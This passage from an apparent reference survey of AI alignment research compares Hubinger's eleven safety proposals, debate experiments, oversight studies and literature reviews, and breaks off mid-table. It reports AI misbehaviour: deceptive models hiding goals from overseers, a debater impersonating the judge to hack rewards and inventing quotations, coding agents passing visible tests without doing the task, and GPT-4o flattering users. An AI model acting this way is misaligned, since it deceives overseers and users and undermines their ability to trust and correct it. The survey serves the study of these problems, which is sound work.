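The clearest example is preference learning, which he expected to reach 0. Training on human preferences is now a normal way to build language models, but systems still exploit the rewards people give them. A score of 0 also looks premature for multi-agent reinforcement learning if developers still lack established ways to keep groups of agents stable. This evidence is less direct because multi-agent reinforcement learning is only one way to study such groups.

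He predicted that interpretability would fall from 6 to 2. The field has grown, as he expected, but in 2025 DeepMind still considered it too immature for many safety uses. His forecast for agent foundations, a small drop from 8 to 7, looks more plausible, since that field still gets very little space in the 2025 Singapore Consensus.

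## How were eleven alignment proposals compared?

In May 2020 Evan Hubinger, then a research fellow at MIRI, compared eleven complete plans for building advanced AI with machine learning. Each plan includes a way to train the system and a way to check it for danger. Critch's scores, by contrast, could help someone choose a research field, which supplies only one part of a safe system.

### Four questions about a plan

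Hubinger asks the same four questions about every plan:

- **Outer alignment:** If a model really pursued the objective people train it on, would they like the result?
- **Inner alignment:** Will training produce a model that really pursues that objective?
- **Training competitiveness:** Could a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals afford to train a system this way without losing the whole lead?
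- **Performance competitiveness:** Would the finished system do the jobs people want advanced AI for?

Inner alignment is the least familiar of these. Hubinger explains it with a maze in Future of Life Institute's 2020 interview, *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*. A model that learns to solve mazes may pick up rules of thumb about when to turn left, or it may learn to plan by searching the possible routes for the best one. A model that searches has its own goal, and training only shows that this goal gave good results on the training mazes. If every training maze had a green door at the exit, the model's goal might be to find green doors instead of exits.

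Hubinger calls a model that runs its own search a mesa-optimizer. The most dangerous kind, a deceptive one, has a different goal from the one its developers intended, understands that it is in training, and behaves well until it no longer has to.

The comparison includes two questions about competitiveness because safety alone is too easy to achieve. Doing nothing causes no catastrophe, but it doesn't stop anyone else from causing one. Suppose a laboratory is a year ahead of its rivals. If a safe training method takes four months longer than the usual one, the laboratory can use it and still finish first. If it takes 15 months longer, a rival finishes first with a less safe system. If the method is quick but the resulting system can't do much, people will build a more useful one.

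Hubinger therefore wants a plan to pass all four tests. A system built that way could reduce the overall risk by showing others how to build safe AI, by helping with alignment research, or by giving its owners a decisive advantage that they could use to prevent a disaster.

### Eleven plans from a few parts

Three kinds of safety check recur in the plans. *Transparency tools* let people look inside a model to see what it has learned. With *intermittent oversight*, an overseer inspects the model at intervals during training. With *relaxed adversarial training*, the training objective includes the overseer's estimate of how likely the model is to do something catastrophic, so training penalizes that risk continuously.

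| Proposal | What the model learns to do | Safety check | Recursive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Earn rewards in a setting meant to favour honesty, cooperation and corrigibility | Transparency tools | No |
| Imitative amplification (first version) | Imitate a person who has the model's help | Intermittent oversight | Yes |
| Imitative amplification (second version) | Imitate a person who has the model's help | Relaxed adversarial training | Yes |
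| Approval-based amplification | Win the approval of a person who has the model's help | Relaxed adversarial training | Yes |
| Microscope AI | Predict data, so that people can study what it learned | Transparency tools | No |
| STEM AI | Solve problems in science, engineering and mathematics | Transparency tools | No |
| Narrow reward modeling | Do one kind of task, with a reward function learned from human feedback | Transparency tools | No |
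| Recursive reward modeling | Do many kinds of task, with feedback from a person who has the model's help | Relaxed adversarial training | Yes |
| Debate | Win arguments against a copy of itself | Transparency tools, which the debaters use on each other | Yes |
| Amplification with an added reinforcement learning objective | Imitate the assisted person, and help that person earn rewards in some environment | Relaxed adversarial training | Yes |
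| Amplification alongside reinforcement learning | Imitate the assisted person, and explain a separate agent that developers later discard | Relaxed adversarial training | Yes |

In a comment on the forum version of Hubinger's overview, Rohin Shah observed that seven of the eleven proposals combine a recursive method for outer alignment with a technique for robustness. A method is recursive here if the model helps people supervise its own training. Two other proposals, reinforcement learning and narrow reward modeling, pair a simpler method with a robustness technique. Microscope AI and STEM AI fit neither pattern.

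So the list is less varied than it looks. Hubinger could also have made it longer, for example by pairing recursive reward modeling with intermittent oversight too, but he didn't think that combination would add much.

Unlike the other proposals, STEM AI would have developers train a system only on abstract technical problems and check that it never models anything else, including people. Without a model of people, the system should have difficulty tricking them. But it couldn't help align later systems, and its inventions might make dangerous AI easier to build.

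### Imitative amplification

Imitative amplification is the plan Hubinger works on most. It uses the amplification operator, Amp(M), a procedure in which a person H answers a question with help from a model M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M). The new M gives the person better help, which improves Amp(M), and the developers then train M to imitate the improved procedure.

Suppose a town wants to know whether to build a bridge. The person splits this into three questions for the model, about cost, traffic and flooding. If the first model answers like one unaided person, a second model that imitates the person using those three answers does the work of four people. In the next round, the second model answers the three questions, so a third model that imitates the person using its answers does the work of 1 + 3 × 4 = 13 people. The total reaches 364 people after five rounds and 88,573 after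 ten.

With perfect imitation and unlimited data, computing power and time, this process would make M answer exactly as Amp(M) does. Paul Christiano named this limit HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is an endless tree of people who answer questions by consulting other people, who consult others in turn.

Outer alignment therefore depends on whether the tree would give good answers. Hubinger is hopeful because the tree contains only people, and developers can choose them and tell them how to work. The people could still give bad answers, by accident or on purpose.

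For inner alignment, the overseer is again a person helped by the model. Intermittent oversight may come too late, because a model that has already become deceptive can try to hide its deception from the overseer. Relaxed adversarial training could prevent deception from developing. But it rewards the model for passing inspection, so the model might learn to make its internals look harmless while remaining dangerous.

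Hubinger suggests that the overseer look for *myopia*, a property easier to recognize than honesty. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to what HCH would say, and ignores the answer's consequences. Such a model should have no reason to deceive, because deception would benefit it only later.

A reader of Hubinger's post described how oversight might fail. A model suddenly realizes that its goals differ from people's and hides this. The overseer then uses the previous version of the model to help examine it, but that version realizes the same thing and hides it too. Hubinger agreed that such a model could be quite difficult to catch, but he hoped that a check for myopia would rule it out before it realized its goals differed.

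Hubinger saw language models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which also learn by imitating text, as an encouraging sign for training competitiveness. He expected imitation to work for reasoning and decision-making but not for fine movement. The safety check could also make training too expensive if few models pass it.

Performance competitiveness depends on whether people can break every hard question into easier ones. The bridge question is easy to break up. But if a scientific problem needs an insight that no group of people working on small pieces would have, neither the tree nor a model that imitates it can solve the problem.

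Approval-based amplification would ease this problem, because a person can approve an idea that nobody in the tree would have thought of. But a model trained to get approval may also produce ideas that only sound good. Hubinger finds similar trade-offs throughout the list.

### Debate

In Hubinger's version of debate, a model called Alice argues against a copy of itself, Bob, in front of a human judge. Each debater can question earlier versions of the other, which makes it harder for either to change its story during the debate. Each can also use transparency tools on the other, and can win by showing the judge evidence of dangerous thinking.

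Debate is outer aligned if giving honest and helpful advice is the best way to win. Alice chooses which position to defend, so Alice will learn to tell the truth if it is the easiest position to defend. Hubinger considers it very uncertain whether it is, because an argument with many parts may be harder to defend than a simple one, regardless of which is true.

The plan for inner alignment is for the debaters to catch each other's deception. But Bob has to defend whatever Alice didn't choose, so developers would have to rule out deception while training Bob to argue for things it doesn't believe. The debaters would also need deceptive models to practise on, which developers are trying to avoid producing.

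Training an AI by having it play against a copy of itself has worked very well in Go and in the video games *Dota 2* and *StarCraft II*. A computer can score those games automatically, but a person must judge each debate. Developers could train a model to predict the person's decisions, but Alice and Bob might then learn to exploit the model's errors.

The case for performance competitiveness rests on a mathematical result that Hubinger cites from a write-up by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano. With cross-examination, arbitrarily strong debaters can convince a judge limited to polynomial time of the right answer to any problem in the class NEXP. Polynomial time means that the judge's work grows like n² or n³ with the size n of the problem, while NEXP includes problems whose solutions take exponential time to check. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

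Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling can solve problems in a class called NP, whose solutions take only polynomial time to check. In theory, debate can settle much harder questions. Hubinger warns that the advantage may be very small in practice, because no real model is arbitrarily strong.

### Microscope AI

Microscope AI is meant to avoid building an agent. Developers train a model to predict data, then use transparency tools to find out what it has learned. People use that knowledge to make better decisions themselves. Chris Olah, whose ideas inspired the plan, had compared visualizations of neural networks to a telescope, which is useful mainly for what it reveals about the stars.

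Strictly speaking, the plan probably fails on outer alignment, which Hubinger defines by what a *perfect* model would do. Christiano's argument about malign belief distributions, which Everitt and colleagues had included in their review, suggests that a perfect predictor might contain hostile agents. But the argument concerns an ideal predictor that no computer could run, so a real one could still be harmless.

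Inner alignment also works differently here, because the aim is to have no mesa-optimizer at all. Developers would stop training if they saw the model searching for ways to achieve something. This line may be hard to draw, because a model that can predict what a good chess player will do next probably has to work out which moves are good.

Hubinger thinks training would be competitive because developers already know how to build powerful predictors, although extracting the knowledge might be slow. He is least sure about performance. Better-informed people might be enough for running a company or planning research, where a few good decisions matter most, but they would not be enough for a factory that needs thousands of quick decisions.

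### What Hubinger left out

Besides building advanced AI through machine learning, Hubinger names three other ways to reduce existential risk and sets them aside:

- finding a fundamentally different way to build AI that is easier to make safe
- developing some other technology that gives its owners a decisive advantage without advanced AI
- getting the world to agree not to build advanced AI, perhaps after a convincing demonstration of the danger

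The overview therefore covers a much narrower range than Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which included regulation as well as design. The four questions also concern one system at a time, so they don't cover the interactions that worried Critch and Krueger in ARCHES.

Hubinger warns that the eleven plans are his own versions, which the people who invented them might not endorse. In some cases he made substantial additions. For example, the original proposal for recursive reward modeling mentions feedback on a model's internal reasoning only as an option, while his version requires it. A weakness in his version may therefore not be a weakness in the original.

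### How firm are the verdicts?

Hubinger's judgements rest almost entirely on argument, and many end in an open question. He doesn't grade or rank the proposals. One reader of his post graded them, partly on how much that reader would trust each system in unfamiliar situations. Microscope AI got the highest grade for trust, and narrow reward modeling got a medium one.

Another commenter thought narrow reward modeling was one of the least trustworthy proposals, because people would have to check it without a model's help. The first reader answered that such help caused more problems than it solved, since repeated selection would favour models that merely score well. The two had read the same descriptions but disagreed about whether the main idea behind seven of the proposals makes a system safer.

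Readers also questioned the criteria. One asked whether the two kinds of competitiveness were separate, since more training usually improves performance. Others replied that most training methods eventually stop improving performance, and that training happens once while poor performance is a continuing disadvantage. The distinction seems worth keeping for plans with a built-in limit, such as microscope AI, which could not run a factory however much it was trained.

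Shah objected to judging outer alignment by the behaviour of a perfect model. For almost any objective, the perfect strategy may be to hack the computer that records the score, so this behaviour is little guide to the models people will actually train. Hubinger's own treatment of microscope AI supports the objection. He considers the plan promising even though it fails this test, and he says much the same of STEM AI. This is hard to reconcile with his view that a plan needs to pass all four tests.

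The plans also depended heavily on tools that did not exist. One commenter found the phrase "transparency tools" vague, and another asked whether software could test a model for myopia. Hubinger replied that nobody knew how hard such a test would be, or whether a person would have to take part.

### Doubts about inner and outer alignment

Shah later questioned whether people could use the inner/outer distinction consistently. In the forum post *Pop quiz*, he describes an AI that writes changes to code and gets a reward when a programmer accepts one. During training, the programmers always judge correctly whether a change is useful. After release, the AI imprisons people and makes them accept useless changes all day.

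Shah asked more than ten full-time alignment researchers what kind of failure this was, and most said outer misalignment. When he added that the AI had known it was in training and had written useful changes to trick the programmers, almost everyone called it inner misalignment. These answers are inconsistent, because the second story only adds detail to the first.

The difficulty is that nobody specified what reward the AI *should* get for a change that a prisoner accepts. If the objective was to write changes that programmers judge useful, the objective was fine and the AI learned something else. If the objective was to get people to click "accept", the AI did what it was trained to do. Another forum post, *Outer vs inner misalignment*, proposes asking whether the main cause was wrong rewards or the way the model generalized. Shah thinks this helps, but many failures have no single main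 cause.

Some commenters defended the distinction. One argued that both stories show inner misalignment, because training never rewarded the AI for behaviour its programmers didn't want. Another argued that both are mainly failures to specify the reward. Each position is consistent, but they give opposite answers, which supports Shah's point.

The overview mostly avoids this objection. Shah recommends using inner and outer alignment to structure a plan instead of to classify failures, and Hubinger mostly does that. A comment on *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* similarly distinguishes two kinds of threat from two requirements for one type of proposal. The boundary between inner and outer alignment is still unclear in the five plans that use relaxed adversarial training, because the overseer's view of the model's thinking is part of the training objective. A check that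 Hubinger classifies as inner alignment could therefore count as outer alignment.

Alex Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2023) argues that a safe system may need neither inner nor outer alignment. Suppose developers want an AI that makes diamonds and train it to maximize an expert's estimate of how many diamonds its plans will produce. If training succeeds completely, the AI will care about the estimate and look for plans that fool the expert. A very capable AI will probably find some.

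Turner thinks developers should use rewards to shape what a model cares about, without expecting it to care about the rewards. He compares the training objective to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. His evidence that this can work is that people come to care about things like having fun without trying to maximize their brain's reward signals.

If Turner is right, Hubinger's first two tests are too strict, because a plan could fail both and still produce a safe system. But human development is a single example, and developers don't know how to reproduce it. They would still need to explain why a particular set of rewards will produce an AI that cares about diamonds.

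Hubinger's later method requires that kind of explanation. A *training story*, as Turner quotes him, consists of a training goal, which describes how the desired model would work internally, and a training rationale, which explains why training will produce that model and not another. The method allows for plans like Turner's, in which the objective differs from the model's goal.

### Debate in recent experiments

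Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have since tested debate more directly in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. In the basic version, Alice solves a problem and earns a reward if the judge accepts the answer. In the debate version, Bob criticizes the solution before the judge votes eight times. Each debater's reward is their share of the votes, so if Alice gets six, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

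Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 60 percent of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or Bob. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Accuracy peaked at 72.6 percent without Bob and 74.7 percent with Bob, and with Bob it stayed close to that peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 percent, so debate closed about 45 percent of the gap (2.1 of 4.7 points).

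Two points of accuracy is a modest gain. The stability is more valuable, because people would use debate for questions with no answer key, where they couldn't tell when to stop training.

The same experiments give reasons to doubt that honesty wins by default. In early trials Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, until Kenton and colleagues imposed limits of up to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often believed them. The researchers expect debaters to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. Debate also took more training steps to reach its peak, which counts against its training competitiveness.

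*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence, reporting that models argued most persuasively for positions they held themselves. Debate needs the truth to have an advantage, and this tendency provides one if the models' beliefs are true.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems and found that debate doesn't help every judge. A critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong answers. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims without checking them.

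Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference in those tests, so a single critique gave most of the benefit. But Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal from Alice helped when the judge was very weak. The results may differ because Elasky and colleagues used debaters that weren't trained to debate.

Hubinger's judge was a person, and the results of debate with human judges are fairly good. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Advice from a single AI, which might be arguing for either statement, didn't help.

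That is a real improvement, but random guessing would score 50 percent. Carro and colleagues also report that accuracy on related questions rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but not by a statistically significant amount. Among AI judges, debate helped GPT-5.2 and seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 slightly worse.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025), an earlier study of claims about COVID-19, also found that debate helped people, by 6.9 percent. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds were more accurate than the people, at 78.5 percent compared with 70.1 percent. So it is too early to say that people make better judges than models.

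None of these experiments used the part of Hubinger's plan in which debaters inspect each other's internals. The experiments are relevant to outer alignment and competitiveness, but they don't test his method for catching a deceptive debater.

### Do people judge better with a model's help?

Amplification trains a model to imitate a person working with the model's help, so it assumes that the pair can do better than the model alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. Groups of three people voted on each answer.

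Unaided groups answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly and Claude Sonnet answered 65.3 percent correctly, but they made different mistakes. People were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7 percent of all the questions, so someone who always knew which answer to trust would have scored 78 percent.

The help didn't bring people close to that. When they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, their accuracy was 61.7 percent, lower than Sonnet's own. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent. They had become more likely to share the model's errors, which are the ones an overseer most needs to catch.

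In a second kind of help, more like amplification, Google's Gemini split each question into smaller ones and left the uncertain ones to people. Accuracy rose to 64.5 percent, about one point above Gemini alone, but people again corrected fewer of the model's mistakes. On one set of questions, Gemini had already answered 96 percent of the smaller questions, so people mostly reviewed its work.

These results show that giving someone a capable assistant is not enough to make them a better overseer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had already cited a review that found people add less when the AI is better than they are at a task. But the results don't refute amplification. The assistants could not search the web, while the models they were compared with could on some questions, and the people had no special training. Hubinger's plan also needs only the people who supply the training data to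 be good at splitting up questions.

### Which plan is closest to current practice?

The safety plan that Google DeepMind published in 2025, with Shah as first author, follows the pattern he had noticed in Hubinger's list. Its two halves are *amplified oversight* and robust training. For oversight, Shah and colleagues want feedback as good as a person could give after understanding all of the AI's reasons and thinking about them for as long as necessary. They use the example of someone trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's answers, as in debate.

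Transparency tools play a smaller part in that plan than in Hubinger's because Shah and colleagues doubt that interpretability is ready. Unready interpretability is a problem for most of the eleven proposals, especially microscope AI, which produces nothing useful unless people can read what the model has learned. Shi and colleagues trained software to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was right, but their methods for choosing between human and AI answers added little on average.

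Companies' current practice looks most like reward modeling. Elasky and colleagues explain that for tasks without an automatic test, developers rely heavily on ratings from human experts or language models and train the system to earn high ones. Hubinger's *narrow* version would keep each system to one kind of task and make it stop in unfamiliar situations, whereas companies sell general assistants. Using AI to help rate other AI brings practice closer to recursive reward modeling. In that plan, however, a person always gives the feedback with the model's help, while in training like Kenton and colleagues' basic version, a model gives it alone.

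## What did annual reviews and publication counts show?

Hubinger picked eleven plans and compared them. Other writers tried to keep up with everything researchers published, sorting it after they had seen it. Some wrote yearly reviews and others counted papers. Their accounts of the field differ a great deal, largely because they intended them for different uses.

### Larks's reviews for donors

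From 2016 to 2021, a blogger writing as Larks reviewed each year's AI safety research for people deciding where to donate. *2019 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* compares this job to what GiveWell does for global health charities and what a securities analyst does for possible investments.

Larks mostly reviewed the research one organization at a time, because donors give to organizations, and compared each one's papers with its budget and with how much more money it could use. In a made-up example, one institute publishes 20 papers on $2 million and another publishes 5 on $200,000. The first does more research, but the second publishes 25 papers per million dollars instead of 10. This comparison is useful to donors but doesn't help a newcomer learn what the papers found.

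In one edition, Larks called MIRI's work a long-shot bet on a particular view of the strategic situation, but thought nobody else could replace it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk did more mainstream work, and the Institute stood out for producing so much on a budget about ten times smaller. Larks admitted having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science" and weighed output against resources subjectively.

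That comparison doesn't work when an organization keeps its research private, as MIRI mostly did by 2020. Sorting by organization can also miss work that doesn't clearly belong to one. A reader pointed out that neither the 2020 nor the 2021 review mentioned infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making. Larks replied that, on reflection, it did seem connected to MIRI.

People also used the reviews as guides to the field. One reader recommended *2016 AI risk literature review and charity comparison* to anyone wanting an overview of papers from MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford. *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review* praised Larks for drawing conclusions about where research was heading, which is much harder than summarizing the research. Larks later described the reviews as a huge amount of "somewhat painful work" and had never been sure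 how many people they helped.

### Shah's review of the arguments

Rohin Shah wrote *AI alignment 2018-19 review* (2020) for people who wanted to follow the debates. It links to more than 300 articles, chosen from about 500. Donors would need the names of researchers and organizations, but the review leaves them out so that readers can judge an argument without relying on their trust in whoever made it.

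Shah put related articles next to each other and warned that the order did not reflect their importance. The topics run from the basic case for AI risk through value learning and robustness to forecasting. Shah found AI safety work hard to group and advised readers not to pay much attention to the headings.

One of the main debates was whether powerful AI would pursue goals at all. According to the traditional argument, a powerful system would not let anyone trick it out of its resources, so it must act as if it were maximizing a utility function, which would make it dangerous. Shah reports that the mathematics does not establish this, because any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Even a rock maximizes a function that gives 1 point for lying still. Shah still considered the intuitive reasons to expect goal-directed AI quite strong.

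Another debate was about how a system that learns what people want by watching them can tell which actions were mistakes, a problem from Everitt and colleagues' review. In the comments on the review, a reader asked why treating every mistake as something the person valued would be a catastrophe. Shah answered that the system would then only imitate people and do about as well as they do, and that the worry was about competitors who wanted something better.

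The review also covers quantilization, a way to improve on a trusted policy without searching for the single best action. The system chooses at random from the top fraction of the actions the policy might take. Suppose the policy is equally likely to take any of 1,000 actions, 10 of which would be catastrophic, so the risk is 1 percent. Choosing from the best-scoring fifth leaves 200 actions, which could include all 10 catastrophic ones, for a worst-case risk of 5 percent. Taking the best fifth again leaves 40 actions and a worst-case risk of 25 percent. A third round leaves 8, all of which could be catastrophic, so the method limits risk when used once but loses that guarantee after a few repetitions.

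Shah also covers researchers who expected AI to go well by default, because they thought sudden jumps in ability were unlikely and hoped early failures would prompt the machine learning community to fix the problems.

Shah's review is a good record of what people were arguing about, but it doesn't reliably show how much work each topic attracted. Shah barely covered interpretability or adversarial examples (inputs with tiny changes that fool a model) because he had not been following those fields closely. He also left out most papers whose main result was a better score on a test, since there was little to say about them.

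### Counting papers by search term

Juric and colleagues counted publications from 1985 to 2019 on the topics Shah had skipped and many others. They divided AI safety into technical safety, AI ethics and AI policy. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar, using terms they had adjusted in Scopus until about 90 percent of sampled results were relevant.

Annual reviews and publication counts showed a significant increase in AI safety research from 2015. Work on AI ethics had been growing since 2003, and much faster since 2010, while AI policy hardly existed as a subject before 2018. Interpretability contributed the most to the field's growth. Reward hacking and interruptibility remained small topics.

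The counts depend heavily on the search terms. These are some of them.

| Topic | What a publication had to contain |
|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | "adversarial examples" |
| Interpretability | "interpretable" or "interpretability", and "artificial intelligence" |
| Value alignment | "value alignment" or "alignment problem", and also "artificial" and "ethics" |
| Interruptibility and corrigibility | "interruptibility" or "corrigibility", and also "AI" and "risk" |
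| AI ethics | Any of several phrases, including "machine ethics" and "friendly AI", or "existential risk" together with "AI" |

A paper on adversarial examples counts even if it is only about a photo-sorting program, while a paper on learning rewards from people counts as value alignment only if it also mentions ethics, which many technical papers have no reason to do. Some of the difference in size between the two topics may therefore come from how the searches were set up. The last row also puts papers on existential risk under ethics, which is odd because later studies treat safety and ethics as largely separate communities.

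The 90 percent figure does not measure how many relevant papers the searches missed. If there are 1,000 relevant papers and a search returns 100 papers, 90 of them relevant, it passes the test but misses 910. Juric and colleagues left out the topic of verification because they couldn't find search terms that returned few irrelevant papers.

The searches also seem to have picked up a lot of ordinary applied research. *Expert Systems with Applications* had the most technical papers of any journal (249). Common keywords included decision trees (1,017 publications) and fuzzy systems (929), which have little to do with the problems in MIRI's agendas. Juric and colleagues acknowledge that their searches may over- or underestimate topics, that the number of places to publish had grown, and that they had not read all the papers.

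They nevertheless call value alignment the most important long-term topic, arguing that a system with the right goals has no incentive to do harm, while other safeguards are hard to guarantee against a system more capable than people. They doubt the long-term value of interpretability because a system could give a plausible but wrong explanation. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither comes from the counts, in which interpretability was far ahead.

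They also found a severe lack of concrete policy proposals. This finding is more useful than the growth figures, because a rising number of papers about AI governance could easily hide that lack.

### Deciding which papers belong

The *TAI safety bibliographic database* (2020) was meant to help donors assess organizations and to give later reviewers a list to build on. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel, who compiled the database, tried to exclude ordinary applied research.

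Riedel and Deibel include a paper only if it is directly motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI go well and contributes something substantial to it. The paper doesn't have to mention transformative AI, but they exclude it if someone would probably have written it without any concern about transformative AI. They sort the included papers into technical safety and "meta safety", which covers forecasting, governance and strategy.

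They aimed for nearly complete coverage only of formal publications since 2016 from 17 organizations with at least some focus on safety, including DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and CHAI. That came to about 360 items. Another 570 or so were older, less formal or from elsewhere. Organizations that worked on a paper together split the credit equally, so a paper from CHAI and DeepMind counted as half a paper for each. The largest contributors to technical safety were CHAI, Bostrom's Oxford institute, DeepMind and OpenAI.

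Technical papers from the 17 organizations fell by almost a third, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. The total across all organizations fell only from 92 to 82, because papers from outside the 17 rose from 19 to 32. Riedel and Deibel's count that included blog posts rose from 125 to 161. There was no similar drop in meta safety.

Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop. The pandemic might have reduced the number of conference papers, but conference papers on meta safety increased. Organizations might not yet have reported their latest work, but that should have affected both subjects. The dating rule made the drop more surprising, because it moved a preprint to a later year when a journal published it. Riedel and Deibel sensibly drew no strong conclusions, and they did not compare changes in each organization's output.

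Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, objected in the comments that the database favoured well-known organizations. It included a paper on robust image recognition by Dan Hendrycks and others, some of them at DeepMind. It left out another of Hendrycks's first-author papers from the same year, which had four times as many citations but no DeepMind co-authors. Riedel added the missing paper but expected to remove it later, along with many of DeepMind's, because he thought they were too close to near-term concerns.

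Steinhardt also suspected that an obscure MIRI paper on verification would be included, while the academic papers that had made the subject productive would not. Riedel agreed this could happen, because MIRI would explain its paper's connection to transformative AI and a non-expert had to rely on such explanations.

Judging research by its motive makes more sense for donors, who want to pay for work that would not happen otherwise, than for someone building a safe system. A verification method works just as well if its inventor never thought about transformative AI.

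A newer database uses citations instead. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, the forum writer Corm (2026) started with about 350 papers that Anthropic's model Claude had found. Corm then collected every paper that cited at least three of them, about 8,000, and had Claude read the roughly 3,000 it was confident were about AI safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers. This method finds work from unfamiliar groups, but it misses relevant papers that cite fewer than three of the starting papers.

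### The shallow reviews

After Larks's reviews ended, a new series partly replaced them. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* (2023) said that, unlike Larks's reviews, it was not mainly meant to direct donations. Its successor, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, is meant to help people look up current work, see who is doing it and read the main criticisms.

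The 2025 review sorts research into about 70 agendas, which are groups of projects with similar methods or aims, or simply the same leaders and collaborators. A project can appear under more than one agenda. The main headings include black-box safety, which shapes or controls a model's behaviour without needing to understand its internals, and white-box safety, which studies those internals. The review also has a section on the large AI companies, so it groups some work by organization, as Larks did.

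Arb Research also labels many agendas by how difficult a situation they are meant for. Work for the worst case assumes AI systems may seek power and deceive their developers from the start. Work for an optimistic case might assume that a model's written reasoning shows what it is really thinking. The labels help because two projects under the same heading may rest on incompatible assumptions.

The review has about 800 links, compared with about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Most of the latest increase must come from a wider search, because Arb Research estimates that the field grows around 20 percent a year, which would have taken 300 links only to 360.

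The researchers used language models to help collect and sort papers, then went through the results by hand. They also tried having AI build the categories, but those weren't very good. Some errors still got through. A reader from AE Studio, one of the organizations covered, found that its three listed works had invented titles, although the links led to real papers.

The table compares some of the agendas in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* with the topics in Shah's review. Shah's review is a good baseline for seeing what has changed because it was also meant to follow current technical work.

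| Agenda in 2025 | What researchers do | Works listed | Closest topic in Shah's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be trying to sabotage it | 22 | None |
| Unlearning | Remove dangerous knowledge or abilities from a trained model | 18 | None |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Check a model's written reasoning for signs of deception | 17 | None |
| Emergent misalignment | Study how training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make a model misbehave generally | 17 | None |
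| Sandbagging tests | Find out whether a model is hiding its abilities | 9 | None |
| Agent foundations | Develop the mathematics of agency and decisions | 10 | Embedded agency and decision theory |
| Debate | Have models argue so that people can judge their answers | 6 | Debate |
| Assistance games | Build assistants that learn what people want while still uncertain about it | 5 | Uncertainty over the utility function |
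| Mild optimization | Get a system to settle for good enough | 4 | Quantilization |

The older ideas are still on the list but make up a small part of it. Most of the new agendas in the table study behavior that researchers can now observe in language models, such as written reasoning or deliberate underperformance. In 2019 researchers could observe much less, so reviewers had more arguments than experiments to report.

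Tests of AI systems, or evals, have grown so much that they now have their own main heading, with 12 agendas and about 180 listed works, some of them repeated. They include tests for scheming, self-replication and knowledge of biological weapons. Research on many people or many AI systems also has a main heading for the first time, which fits Critch's view that such work deserved more attention, but its six agendas list only 62 works. Arb Research estimates that 5 to 10 people work full time on one of these agendas, which is about aligning markets, institutions and cultures, compared with more than 100 on red-teaming, in which researchers attack models to find their weaknesses.

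## Where does each scheme place the same failure?

Arb Research sorted the technical work of 2025 into about 70 agendas. The schemes from 2014 to 2020 have far fewer categories, so cases that differ in important ways can fall into the same category. Four recent cases show where this happens. The schemes' creators did not classify these cases, so the placements are this reference's own reading.

### Four cases

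**Coding agents can pass tests without doing the task.** *SpecBench* (2026) gives them 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents can see tests that check each feature separately, but not the tests that use the features together. Every leading agent did almost perfectly on the visible tests and worse on the hidden ones, and the gap grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the amount of code.

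**Keeping prices high.** *Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses competing sellers whose programs set prices by Q-learning, the trial-and-error method that Rainbow used on the grids. The programs don't communicate and nobody tells them to collude, but prices can still settle above the competitive level.

**Deliberate harm.** Anthropic (2025) reported that a criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal personal data from at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Engadget's *Anthropic admits its AI is being used to conduct cybercrime* reports that the criminal threatened to publish the data and demanded six-figure ransoms from some victims.

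**Flattery.** In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It began restoring the previous version within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company partly blames a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### The placements

| Scheme and rule | Tests | Prices | Deliberate harm | Flattery |
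|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes of response, 2014: where would a safeguard act? | Several: internal, external | Several: societal, internal | Several: societal, external, internal | Several: internal, societal |
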